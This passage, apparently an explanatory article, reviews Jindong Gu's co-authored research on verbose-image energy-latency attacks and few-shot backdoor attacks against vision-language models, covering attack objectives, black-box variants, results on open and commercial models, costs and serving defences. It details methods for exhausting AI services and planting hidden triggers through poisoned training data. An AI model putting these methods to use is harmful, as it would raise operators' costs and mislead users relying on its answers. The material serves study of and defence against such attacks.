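# Jindong Gu on resource-exhaustion and backdoor attacks against vision-language systems

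## Who Jindong Gu is, and how availability and integrity attacks differ from jailbreaks

Vision-language models are AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in text. People use them for tasks such as captioning photographs and reading charts. The best-known attack on them is the jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Jindong Gu, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford and Google, has helped study two other attacks on systems that interpret images. In an energy-latency attack, someone alters an image so slightly that people hardly notice, and the model writes a far longer answer than the picture calls for, which uses up electricity and computing time. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with training images so that a model learns a hidden rule to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern,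 called the trigger, appears in a picture.

### Gu's career and part in the papers

Gu finished a doctorate at the University of Munich in 2022, under Volker Tresp, and in 2023 was a postdoctoral researcher in Philip Torr's computer vision group at Oxford. These dates come from *Jindong Gu*, an undated biography that UCSP, a Peruvian university, posted online for a lecture. According to the biography, Gu also worked on the Gemini Safety team at Google DeepMind (Gemini is Google's family of large models), then moved to a Google team called CAIR to work on the reliability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps.

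Gu's exact current post is less clear. In *Responsible Generative AI*, a set of slides dated 28 February 2025, Gu (2025) gave the titles Senior Research Fellow at Oxford and Faculty Scientist at Google DeepMind. The Peruvian biography presumably came later, since it puts the DeepMind work in the past. The University of Oxford's undated staff profile, *Jindong Gu*, lists the titles "Senior Researcher" at Oxford and part-time "Faculty Researcher" at Google. The titles vary, but all three pages agree on the double affiliation, so it is certain for early 2025 but only probable for late 2026.

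Gu has also commented briefly on the largest risks from AI in *Jindong Gu*, a profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks. Gu calls the responsible development and deployment of AI "crucial for safeguarding humanity's future" and speaks of public trust, transparency and accountability. Asked for an example of relevant research, Gu names responsible text-to-image generation, and does not mention energy-latency attacks or backdoors.

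Gu is the third author of both conference papers on these attacks. *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which has seven authors, presented the energy-latency attack at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024), which has six, presented the backdoor attack at AAAI, a general AI conference. Gu had a larger role in a follow-up that extends the first attack to video. *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) lists Gu and the first author, Kuofeng Gao of Tsinghua University, as equal contributors. Gu was not a corresponding author on any of the three papers.

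Gu's single-author *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) covers both attacks, but gives backdoors far more space. Gu sets five requirements for generative models: truthful content, no toxic content, no compliance with harmful instructions, no leaking of training data, and output that people can identify as machine-made. Backdoors get a section in the technical preliminaries, which cites the few-shot paper, and further sections under language models and image generators. Energy-latency attacks get one sentence, which mentions them as a further aim an attacker might have, and half of a bullet point on cybersecurity in finance, which cites the verbose-image paper. (The reference in the first of these leads, apparently by mistake, to a different paper by some of the same people, on defending against backdoors.) The imbalance is understandable, since all five requirements concern what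 a model produces, while an energy-latency attack mainly affects how much it produces.

### How a model writes an answer

A vision-language model builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model turns the image and the question into numbers, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. It then adds that token to the text so far and does the calculation again. If $x$ is the image, $c$ the question and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product of the single steps:

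$$P(y_1,\dots,y_N \mid x,c)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},x,c)$$

The image $x$ appears in every factor, so changing it can shift the probabilities at every step. Each token also depends on all the tokens before it. As Gao and colleagues point out, this makes it hard for an attacker to prolong a sentence that is heading for its usual ending unless its earlier words change too.

A model stops generating its answer when it picks the end-of-sequence token, a special entry in its vocabulary, or reaches a maximum length set in advance. Suppose, unrealistically, that the end-of-sequence token had the same probability $p$ at every step and that there were no maximum. The average answer would take $1/p$ steps, so ten steps if $p$ is one in ten and two hundred if $p$ is one in two hundred. In a real model the probability varies from step to step (it is low after "a dog on the" and high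 after "a dog on the beach."), but the length of the answer still depends heavily on it. Each additional token requires another round of computation, so energy use and response time grow roughly in line with the length of the answer.

Current models usually pick randomly from the likelier tokens instead of always taking the top one, so the same photograph can get a short caption on one run and a longer one on the next. An attacker can make a long answer more likely without fixing its exact wording or where it ends.

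### Perturbations, and what an attacker has to know

A perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, kept small enough that people hardly notice it. The attacker replaces the image $x$ with $x+\delta$ and keeps the size of $\delta$ at or below a fixed limit $\epsilon$. In the most common version of this rule, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, which might be a few steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Gu traces the idea to Szegedy and colleagues, who found in 2013 that an imperceptible change of this kind can make a neural network misclassify an image.

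An image can be changed slightly in a huge number of ways, nearly all of them harmless. To find a harmful change, attackers use the gradient, which measures how fast a chosen score would rise or fall as each pixel value changed. Developers also use gradients when they train a model, but they adjust its parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce its errors, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image. Against a classifier, the score could be the model's error on the correct label, which the attacker tries to raise. To get a long answer, the attacker could instead try to lower the probability of the end-of-sequence token.

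The standard procedure, called projected gradient descent, does this in many small steps:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}L(f(x+\delta_t),y))\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y$ the correct answer and $L$ the error. The sign function keeps only the direction to move each pixel value, $\alpha$ is the step length, and clipping pulls back any value past the limit. An older method takes a single step of the full size, which is quicker but, Gu notes, less effective. To push a score down instead of up, the attacker changes the plus sign to a minus.

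Computing this gradient directly requires the model's architecture and parameters. An attacker who has them is in the white-box setting, which is realistic for open models that anyone can download. In the black-box setting, which covers most commercial services, the attacker can at most send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Such an attacker can try transfer, which means building the perturbation on an open model (a surrogate) and then using it on the closed one. Transfer often works, which is surprising because the two models may have quite different architectures. Gu cites experiments in which images made this way misled Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Those images were meant to make the model misread a picture, so their success is weak evidence that an image can also make a closed model keep generating text. Gao's team assumes white-box access in the main experiments of both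 papers and treats the black-box case separately, as the harder one.

### What goes wrong, and for whom

Computer security has long sorted attacks by the property they damage. An attack on availability makes a service slow down or stop. An attack on integrity makes its answers wrong in a way the attacker chose. (Confidentiality is the third traditional property, and attacks that extract a model's training data belong there.)

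The energy-latency attack targets availability. Gao and colleagues compare it to denial of service, where attackers typically flood a website with so many requests that ordinary visitors cannot get through. A verbose image (the team's name for an image perturbed to draw out a very long answer) has a similar effect, but it works by increasing the computation needed for a single request instead of multiplying requests. The operator pays for the extra computation, and other users may wait longer. The text doesn't have to be offensive or dangerous, and can be just a rambling caption about a kitchen.

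The kind of backdoor that Liu and colleagues study attacks integrity. For example, a backdoored program for identifying rare birds would do well on ordinary photographs, so its owner would have no reason to suspect it. But when a photograph contained the trigger, the program would report a kestrel, whatever bird was in the picture, and this would harm whoever relied on the answer. Unlike an ordinary misclassification, this error is planned, and the attacker can produce it at will.

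A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, though the model may remain available and its answer may be accurate. Developers usually train a language model first on examples of good behaviour and then on human ratings of its responses, partly so that it will decline requests such as instructions for building a bomb. A jailbreak gets past that training. The attacker is often the user, who gets the answer they asked for, while any harm falls on third parties. Defences against jailbreaks therefore help little against availability and integrity attacks. A filter that scans answers for dangerous content would pass both the rambling kitchen caption and the word "kestrel".

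These categories overlap. Attackers can also use image perturbations for jailbreaks, and Gu reports one study in which a single altered image made a model comply with a wide range of harmful requests. The attacker's aim, rather than the technique, therefore determines the type of attack. Researchers have planted backdoors that, instead of causing a wrong label, make a language model refuse harmless questions, which looks more like a loss of availability. Verbose images somewhat reduce accuracy, because the longer captions mention more objects that are not in the picture. However, the attacker does not choose those objects, which are a by-product of the captions' length.

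### Attacks at use and attacks in training

Attacks also differ in when they happen. An attacker who sends a verbose image acts while the model is in use and doesn't change the model. The next user's photograph gets a normal answer, and the attacker has to keep sending images to sustain the attack. An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, by slipping altered examples into the training data. The developer unknowingly trains on them, and the hidden rule stays in the model until someone finds it or trains it away. The attacker needs access to the data before training, and someone still has to show the model the trigger afterwards.

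In the few-shot paper, the attack comes late in training. Few-shot learning means learning to recognise new classes from a few labelled examples of each, and a developer typically starts from a model that has already learned general visual features from a large public collection. Liu and colleagues assume that this first stage is clean and that the attacker tampers only with the few new examples. The attacker never touches the finished system but still knows a good deal, having access to the same pre-trained model and knowing which learning method the developer uses.

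The way researchers classify these threats has changed slightly over time. In 2024, Gu described four main attacks on language models: prompt injection, which overrides an application's instructions; prompt extraction, which reveals them; jailbreaks; and backdoors. Gu mentioned energy-latency attacks only briefly, under prompt injection. *Safety at Scale*, a 2025 survey of large-model safety, gives them their own category, alongside backdoors, data poisoning, and jailbreak and prompt-injection attacks. Dblp, an online index of computer-science papers, lists Gu as one of the survey's 48 authors. A separate category fits better because an attacker can exhaust a model with a picture alone, without overriding anyone's instructions.

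Gao's team attacks vision-language models directly, and the harm depends on those models generating text. Liu's team mainly attacks image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes and don't generate text. The paper's link to vision-language systems is a test on the image encoders of CLIP, a model trained on paired images and text. An image encoder turns a picture into numbers for the rest of a system to use.

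## How verbose images make a model write too much

Gao and colleagues first measured the energy use and response time of their vision-language models, and found that both rose roughly in a straight line with the number of tokens written. The line doesn't quite pass through zero, presumably because a model has to process the picture before it writes anything. BLIP-2, one of the models, used 16.08 joules on captions that averaged 8.82 tokens and 321.59 joules on answers that averaged 226.72, so answers about 26 times as long used 20 times the energy. An attacker can therefore waste electricity by making the model write more, without targeting the hardware.

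### Two earlier attacks

The idea of attacking a model's energy use came from Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*. They looked for inputs of ordinary size that take far more energy than usual to process. One of their methods exploits chips that save work by skipping multiplications by zero. Many neural networks produce a lot of zeros internally, because a common component turns every negative number into zero. An image that leaves fewer zeros gives the chip more to do. To find one, the attacker minimises

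$$-\sum_{l}\lVert a_l\rVert_2$$

where $a_l$ is the list of internal values (activations) in layer $l$ and the double bars measure its overall size.

The effect on images was modest, but language models' energy use and response time rose by up to about 30 times. For text, Shumailov and colleagues used an evolutionary search instead of the formula. It found inputs that break up into unusually many tokens and also make the model write more. A 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. Gao and colleagues describe sponge examples as a way to add computation inside the model. Their description fits the formula for images, but leaves out that the strongest results already came partly from longer output.

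In *NICGSlowDown*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2022) directly tried to make captions longer. Their targets were small captioning programs that joined an image-recognition network to an older type of text generator and could write at most 60 tokens. The attack lowers the scores of the end-of-sequence token and of the words that the program chose for its caption. Lowering the word scores is meant to change the earlier words so that the caption doesn't reach its usual ending. The attack increased the number of writing steps by up to 483.86%, to nearly six times the original.

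Gao and colleagues thought that neither method suited vision-language models. Shumailov's team had designed sponge examples mainly for language models, and Chen's team had worked with much smaller captioners. NICGSlowDown also needs a particular caption to steer the model away from, but a model that picks its words partly at random has no single caption. In the conference paper, Gao and colleagues concluded that the older methods "cannot be directly applied". In the video follow-up, they wrote more mildly that the methods leave room for improvement, which fits the experiments better, since both methods did lengthen answers.

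### The three objectives

The attacker would like to maximise the number of tokens, $N$, but $N$ is a whole number that jumps as the image changes, so it has no useful gradient. Gao and colleagues instead minimise three scores that change smoothly with the altered image $x'$. The end-token objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_1(x')=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^{\mathrm{EOS}}(x')$$

where $f_i^{\mathrm{EOS}}(x')$ is the probability that the model stops at step $i$. The formula gives the average chance of stopping over the whole answer. The team averages over every position because random word choice makes it impossible to know in advance where an answer will end.

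Lowering this average is not enough by itself, for the same reason that led Chen's team to change the earlier words too. The other two objectives therefore push the model off its usual caption, without naming any words to avoid. The uncertainty objective works on single tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_2(x')=\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_i(x'),\,\mathcal{U}\big)$$

Here $f_i(x')$ is the model's probability distribution over tokens at step $i$, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens it equals $\log V$ minus the entropy of $f_i$, so it is zero when every token is equally likely and largest when the model is certain of one token. Minimising it makes the model less certain of each token and more likely to drift from its usual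 output.

The uncertainty objective also pushes down the probability of the end-of-sequence token, which is often close to 1 at the end of a caption. If a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary gave every token equal probability, it would have a one in 32,000 chance of stopping at any given step. A faint perturbation cannot get near that extreme, but it can shift the probabilities in that direction, which helps the attacker get longer output.

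The diversity objective looks at the answer as a whole. While writing a token, the model represents it internally as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. Stacking the hidden states $g_1,\dots,g_N$ of all the tokens gives a matrix, and the rank of that matrix counts how many independent directions the hidden states point in. If the model wrote the same thing over and over, the rows would be nearly alike and would point in few clearly different directions. The team wants a high rank, but rank also moves in whole numbers and is very hard to optimise. They replace it with the nuclear norm, written $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its separate directions):

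$$\mathcal{L}_3(x')=-\big\lVert[\,g_1(x');\,g_2(x');\,\cdots;\,g_N(x')\,]\big\rVert_*$$

The minus sign turns maximising the nuclear norm into a minimisation problem. The nuclear norm only approximates the rank. Doubling every hidden state would double the norm but leave the rank unchanged, so the attack can improve this score somewhat without making the answer more varied.

The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the three, $\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_1+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_2+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_3$, by projected gradient descent, keeping the perturbation within its limit. Fixed weights would work badly, because the three scores differ hugely in size and improve at different speeds. The end-token score is an average of probabilities and can never exceed 1, while the uncertainty score adds up a number for every token. At each step $t$ the team therefore sets

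$$\lambda_j(t)=\frac{\lVert\mathcal{L}_2\rVert_1}{\lVert\mathcal{L}_j\rVert_1}\cdot\frac{1}{\mathcal{T}_j(t)}$$

using the scores from the step before. The first fraction brings all three to the same scale. $\mathcal{T}_j(t)$ depends on the logarithm of the step number and shifts the balance between the objectives as the optimisation goes on. The team also blends each new weight with earlier ones so that the weights don't lurch about. On BLIP-2, answers averaged 152 tokens without the time-dependent part and the blending, and 227 with both.

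### Results on four open models

Gao and colleagues tested four open models from 2022 and 2023: BLIP, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. BLIP is small, with 224 million parameters, while InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 each contain a language model with 7 billion. The team took 1,000 images from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 1,000 from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, capped answers at 512 tokens, ran everything on one GPU and averaged over three runs. The attack was white-box. On MS-COCO the average answer lengths, in tokens, were:

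| Model | Original image | Random noise | Sponge examples | NICGSlowDown | Verbose image | Rise from original to verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10.03 | 9.98 | 65.83 | 179.42 | 318.66 | 31.8 times |
| BLIP-2 | 8.82 | 9.55 | 22.53 | 103.54 | 226.72 | 25.7 times |
| InstructBLIP | 63.79 | 62.76 | 92.69 | 93.70 | 140.35 | 2.2 times |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.29 | 45.15 | 220.30 | 232.80 | 321.35 | 7.1 times |

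Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the effect comes from the attack's particular pattern. The attack increased BLIP-2's response time from 0.39 to 7.97 seconds. When BLIP-2 answered questions about a picture, the attack also lengthened its answers from about 6 tokens to 272.

The paper's headline figure is a 7.87-fold increase in output length on MS-COCO. This is the sum of the four models' average lengths for verbose images, 1,007.08 tokens, divided by the sum for the original images, 127.93. The 8.56-fold figure for ImageNet is calculated the same way. Averaging the four models' ratios would give about 17, and neither number describes any of the models well. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports a similar spread in response time, from roughly 2 times for InstructBLIP to 24 times for BLIP.

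The ratios also tend to be higher for models that normally write short answers. BLIP's ratio is more than four times MiniGPT-4's, but a verbose image added about 1,784 joules to each MiniGPT-4 answer and only 397 to each BLIP answer, so the attack would add more per answer to the electricity bill for MiniGPT-4.

Coping better with random word choice can't explain all of the gain that verbose images show over NICGSlowDown. When the team repeated the BLIP-2 test with the model always taking the most likely token, which removes the randomness, the lead of verbose images shrank from 2.2 times to 1.7, as the team's explanation would predict. But the lead was smaller still, at 1.4 times, when the model picked at random from the ten most likely tokens.

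Later teams have rerun the attack, with widely varying results for InstructBLIP. In *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) increased its output from 11.63 tokens per ordinary picture to 1,003.86, or 86 times as many, using a cap of 1,024 tokens and five times as many optimisation steps as Gao's team. In *LingoLoop Attack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the same cap but fewer steps than Gao's team, and increased output from 86.11 tokens to 332.29, or 3.9 times as many. Much of the difference between the two ratios comes from the different starting points. Fu's team also tested the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, whose answers on MS-COCO grew to about four to five times their usual length, so the weakness is not limited to models from 2022 and 2023.

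### Which objectives do the work

Gao and colleagues tested the three objectives separately and in combination on BLIP-2. Ordinary MS-COCO captions averaged 9 tokens. The diversity objective alone raised this to 104, the end-token objective to 119 and the uncertainty objective to 140. Pairs gave between 151 and 178, and all three together gave 227. The end-token objective targets stopping directly, but the uncertainty objective had a larger effect on its own. It makes stopping less likely and also changes the earlier words.

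But when Fu and colleagues ran the end-token objective by itself on a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they got an average of 844 tokens out of a possible 1,024. The complete verbose-image attack produced only 328 on the same model with the same number of steps. The comparison is a little unfair to verbose images, because Gao's team had tuned the weights on BLIP-2 with more than three times as many steps. Even so, it weakens the case that a very long answer needs all three objectives.

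Fu and colleagues also object to the form of two of these objectives. A model is much likelier to stop after a punctuation mark than after an adjective, so when an objective treats every position alike, some of the effort is wasted on positions where the answer would rarely end. Giving more weight to the risky positions raised the average from 844 to 927 tokens. Their objection to the diversity objective is more fundamental. They found that the longest answers went with smaller, less varied hidden states, because the model was repeating itself. They therefore shrink the hidden states, roughly the opposite of what Gao's team does. Shrinking alone gave only 562 tokens, but their full method reached the cap. Variety can evidently help a model leave its usual caption, but after that, repetition seems to be the more reliable way to keep it writing.

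### Very long answers, very short ones and invented objects

Gao and colleagues found that verbose images tend to produce either a very long answer or a short one, with fewer in between, which average lengths don't show. BLIP's answers averaged 319 tokens, with a standard deviation of 208. Some of the short answers, mainly from BLIP and BLIP-2, are ordinary failures of the attack. Others, mainly from InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, are refusals such as "I am sorry, but I cannot describe the image." A refusal uses very little of the operator's computing power, but it leaves the user without a description.

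Luo and colleagues trace this unreliability to the attack's gradient, which is computed from the probabilities in a single pass through the model. A small change to an early word can alter the rest of the answer in ways those probabilities did not cover. In their rerun on LLaVA, another open model, only 42% of verbose images produced an extra-long answer.

The long answers are also much less accurate. Gao and colleagues measured the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture, using a separate image-analysis model to list what was there. On MS-COCO the share rose from 11% to 80% for BLIP, from 12% to 52% for BLIP-2, from 24% to 56% for InstructBLIP and from 19% to 47% for MiniGPT-4. One original photograph got the caption "A cat looking at a television screen turned on." The verbose version led BLIP to describe bears, a leopard, pizzas and a green car. Attention maps, which estimate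 which parts of a picture influenced the answer, showed the influence spreading from the main object to the whole image. The team suspects this spread is linked to the longer answers but did not test it.

Verbose images also make the model's answers less accurate. *ChronoPatch* (2026), a paper on black-box versions, defines energy-latency attacks as targeting availability "rather than degrading model accuracy", which fairly describes the attacker's aim but not the effect. Longer answers have more room for mistakes, but the figures above are shares, which do not rise just because an answer contains more objects. The uncertainty objective pushes the model towards words to which it assigns lower probability, so some of the error probably comes from the method itself. Chen and colleagues reported the same problem with NICGSlowDown, which lowered a standard caption score, based on overlap with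 human captions, by between 69% and 100%.

Sponge examples kept BLIP-2's captions far closer to the human ones, but lengthened them only to 23 tokens. In these experiments, the attacks that produced very long captions also made them inaccurate. A blind person who relied on those captions would be misinformed even if the server could handle the extra work.

### Verbose videos

In the follow-up of April 2024, Gao and colleagues extended the attack to models that describe video. They kept the end-token and uncertainty objectives and replaced the diversity objective. Neighbouring frames of a clip usually show much the same scene, which helps a model settle on one short description. The new objective tries to make the frames disagree:

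$$\mathcal{L}_3(X')=-\big\lVert[\,h_1(X');\,h_2(X');\,\cdots;\,h_M(X')\,]\big\rVert_*$$

Here $X'$ is the altered video and $h_j$ is the list of numbers that the model extracts from frame $j$ of $M$. The mathematics is the same as for images, but it applies to these numbers extracted from the input instead of to the tokens the model generates.

The team used 500 clips from each of two collections, MSVD and TGIF, and gave the models eight frames per clip. Average output length rose to 4.04 times its original level on MSVD and 4.14 times on TGIF. These are again ratios of summed lengths, and the increase again varied widely between models. On MSVD, VideoChat-2 went from 13.97 tokens to 165.77, about 12 times as many, while Video-Vicuna and Video-LLaMA each wrote roughly three times as much. On Video-LLaMA, the new method produced 180 tokens, barely more than NICGSlowDown's 173. The share of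 invented objects also rose, though less dramatically than with images, from 28% to 37% for VideoChat-2 and from 46% to 64% for Video-LLaMA.

A special method for video seems worthwhile, at least on VideoChat-2. Turning each of the eight frames into a verbose image and joining them gave 105 tokens, and replacing the new diversity objective with the old one gave 134, compared with 166 for the full video method. The end-token objective alone raised the average only from 13.97 to 27.66 tokens, while the uncertainty objective alone reached 120 and the frame objective 92. The same end-token objective took Qwen2.5-VL-3B most of the way to its length cap, so how much an attacker gains by suppressing the end of an answer appears to depend heavily on the model.

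## What an attacker would need to exhaust a real service

Gao and colleagues tested verbose images on open models with a single GPU. A commercial service is harder to attack because the attacker usually can't see the model's parameters and would have to send an image many times to do much damage. The operator can also cap the length of answers and spread the work so that one slow request doesn't hold up the others. Researchers have since tested most of these obstacles, though rarely in combination.

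### Images built on a different model

To test transfer, Gao and colleagues built images on each of their four models and showed them to the others. On MS-COCO, the average answer lengths in tokens were:

| Target model | Original image | Built on BLIP | Built on BLIP-2 | Built on InstructBLIP | Built on MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10.03 | 318.66 | 14.51 | – | – |
| BLIP-2 | 8.82 | 36.09 | 226.72 | 140.05 | 140.88 |
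| InstructBLIP | 63.79 | 91.94 | 109.01 | 140.35 | 100.08 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.29 | 229.10 | 296.77 | 270.73 | 321.35 |

The attack is white-box when the image was built on the target model itself. The two gaps mark results omitted because they look like recording errors. For images built on MiniGPT-4 and shown to BLIP, the paper reports 48.50 tokens in 10.23 seconds, about 0.21 seconds per token. That matches MiniGPT-4's speed, whereas BLIP needs only about 0.016 seconds per token. The times for images built on InstructBLIP likewise match InstructBLIP's own speed.

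Transferred images worked nearly as well on MiniGPT-4 as the white-box attack, but images made using BLIP-2 hardly affected BLIP. Similarity between models probably helps, since InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both build on BLIP-2 and use the same language model, Vicuna-7B. But similarity can't fully explain the transfer, because images made using the older BLIP also worked on MiniGPT-4.

In *VLMInferSlow*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) got much worse results when they transferred verbose images to four small models, only one of which, BLIP, had also been in Gao's test. On MS-COCO, the change in answer length ranged from a 7% fall to an 8% rise. Ordinary JPEG compression had a larger effect on BLIP, lengthening its captions by 29%. An attacker therefore can't rely on transfer, although sending the image a few times would show whether it had worked.

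### Attacks that need less knowledge

Luo and colleagues object that earlier methods make the end of an answer less likely instead of optimising its length directly. Length has no usable gradient, so their verbose-text induction attack begins with trial and error. A small language model writes prompts and gets a reward for each token the target's language model produces in response. The attack then alters an image until the target's internal representation of it resembles that of the best prompt.

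With 100 photographs and a cap of 1,024 tokens, answers averaged at least 1,014 tokens on all four models tested. Verbose images averaged 519 on LLaVA and 809 on Qwen2-VL. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* credits the new attack with more than 10,000 tokens from one query, but the cap rules that out for these experiments. The attacker needs the parameters of the target's image encoder and of the part that connects it to the language model. Luo and colleagues say the attacker doesn't need the language model's parameters, but the method uses its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. The method could suit an attack on a company that has retrained the language part of an open model and kept the rest.

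*VLMInferSlow* dispenses with the parameters altogether. Kuofeng Gao, the first author of the verbose-image papers, is also a co-author of this one, which calls the white-box assumption "unrealistic" for models that companies offer only through an online interface. Without a gradient, the attacker estimates one by adding faint random patterns to the image and seeing how a score changes:

$$\hat{\nabla}L(\delta)=\frac{1}{2\eta q}\sum_{i=1}^{2q}\mu_i\,L(\delta+\eta\mu_i)$$

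Here $\delta$ is the current perturbation, $\mu_i$ a random pattern, $\eta$ its strength and $2q$ the number of trials. The sum gives more weight to patterns that raise the score $L$, so the estimate points roughly towards longer answers. The score combines the answer's length with two terms like those of Gao's team, one for the end-of-sequence token and one for uncertainty. The search takes 500 rounds of at least two queries each.

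*VLMInferSlow* reports an increase in computation of up to 128.47%, but that figure is the increase in answer length for one model, an open version of Flamingo. That model's energy use rose by 115% and its response time by 106%. Across the four models, answers on MS-COCO grew by an average of 82%, far less than in Gao's white-box tests. However, when the *VLMInferSlow* team ran the white-box attack on BLIP, captions grew by only 125%, compared with nearly 32 times in the original paper, so the results depend heavily on the set-up.

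The method also assumes that the service returns the probabilities of many candidate tokens along with its text. Withholding those probabilities gives an operator only partial protection. When the team optimised only for length, which anyone can measure from the answer itself, Flamingo's answers still grew by 64%.

### Tests on commercial models

*ChronoPatch*, which appeared in November 2026, describes an attack that uses only the length of the finished answer. The attack places small patches on the picture, covering at most 5% of it. It keeps the patches that produce the longest answers, then mixes and mutates them. A second stage weakens the patches as far as it can while the answer stays long. The patches may still be visible up close, unlike the faint changes in a verbose image.

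The team also tried the attack on three commercial models, using at most 500 queries per service. Answers became 81.5% longer for ChatGPT-5, 42.4% longer for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 37.6% longer for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Response times rose to 2.25, 1.82 and 2.29 times their normal level, respectively. This appears to be the only published test of such an image attack on recent commercial models. All three companies have since released stronger models, and there seems to be no such test of those.

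The result shows that an attacker can lengthen a closed model's answers, but only modestly, and the paper doesn't report how many images each figure is based on. The response times are also hard to interpret. If time grows roughly in proportion to length, Claude's 38% longer answers should have taken about 38% more time, but they took 129% more. Server load, network delays or hidden reasoning could explain the extra time.

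Larger models may also be harder to attack. In the open Qwen3-VL family, 500 queries were enough to push answers to the length cap for 92% of images on the 2-billion-parameter model, but only 36% on the 32-billion-parameter model. With more queries, the attack still more than doubled the length of the larger model's answers.

### What the attack costs

Making a verbose image takes far more energy than a single use of it wastes. Gao and colleagues measured both on BLIP-2. Subtracting the 16 joules that an ordinary caption uses gives the number of times an attacker must send the image before it wastes more energy than it took to make:

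| Optimisation steps | Energy to make the image (joules) | Average answer (tokens) | Extra energy per use (joules) | Uses to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,594 | 70 | 121 | 55 |
| 500 | 36,537 | 175 | 270 | 136 |
| 1,000 | 67,231 | 227 | 306 | 220 |

In the full attack, the image takes 442 seconds to make and adds about 7.6 seconds of computing time per use. The added time matches the time spent making the image after about 58 uses, while matching the energy spent takes more uses. An attacker who only wanted to break even quickly would stop work on the image early and accept shorter answers.

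The amounts of energy are also small. Making the image takes 67,231 joules, less than a fiftieth of a kilowatt-hour, which any attacker can afford. But the attacker would have to use it nearly 12,000 times to waste one kilowatt-hour of the operator's electricity. Doing real damage would therefore take a very large number of requests, however much energy the image took to make.

Gao and colleagues accept this and suggest borrowing from distributed denial of service, by sending as many copies of the same image as possible at once. They imagine a company doing this to bring down a competitor and take its customers. They don't consider whether the operator would notice the copies. Identical files are easy to recognise, and an operator could return a stored answer or limit how often an account may submit the same picture. (Storing only the model's processing of the picture wouldn't help much,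 because most of the cost comes from writing the answer.)

The attacker could get past a filter for exact duplicates by changing a few pixels or saving each copy slightly differently. Software that looks for near-duplicates could still catch these copies, since a verbose image has to look like the original photograph. The attacker would then need many different photographs and would have to optimise each one separately. Duplicate detection probably wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but it would make it harder to create one image and send it thousands of times. None of these studies tested duplicate detection.

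Who pays for the answers also matters. Many services charge by the token, so an attacker with an ordinary account would pay for every long answer, and the operator would earn money from it. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses an example price of $1.50 per million output tokens. At that price, the 218 tokens that a verbose image adds on BLIP-2 would cost about three hundredths of a cent. Free and flat-rate services are more exposed. So is a small company whose app passes strangers' photographs to a paid model, because the company pays for the answers.

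### Whether other users have to wait

Response times measured on one request at a time show how long the sender waits, but an attacker needs to slow the service for other users. Wang, Fan and colleagues measured that effect by sending prompts designed to produce extremely long answers to Qwen3-8B, a text model, running on vLLM, a widely used program for serving many users at once. Even when these prompts made up 50–75% of requests, normal users waited only about 3–5.7% longer for the first token of their answers, and each later token took about 7% longer.

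The small effect is due to continuous batching, a way of sharing a GPU. The server writes one token for each request in a batch, checks whether any answer has finished and gives a free place to the next request in the queue. A very long answer keeps its own place occupied, but short requests continue to pass through the others. For a batch with $B$ places, the team derives a bound on the average extra wait that one hostile request causes another user:

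$$\text{extra wait}\le\frac{T_{\text{prefill}}}{B}$$

$T_{\text{prefill}}$ is the time the server needs to read the hostile request before it starts writing. The length of the hostile answer doesn't appear in the bound.

The bound holds only while the server has spare memory and capacity. Each unfinished answer uses more memory as it gets longer, and when memory runs out, new requests have to wait. The team then describes a different attack that targets the server's scheduling and causes much longer delays.

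The experiment used no images, but once a model has read a verbose image, its long answer should take up a place in the batch in the same way. This weakens Gao's comparison with denial of service more than the difficulty of transfer does. Verbose images can still raise the operator's costs, but a few are unlikely to noticeably slow a well-run service for other users.

### The dispute over length limits

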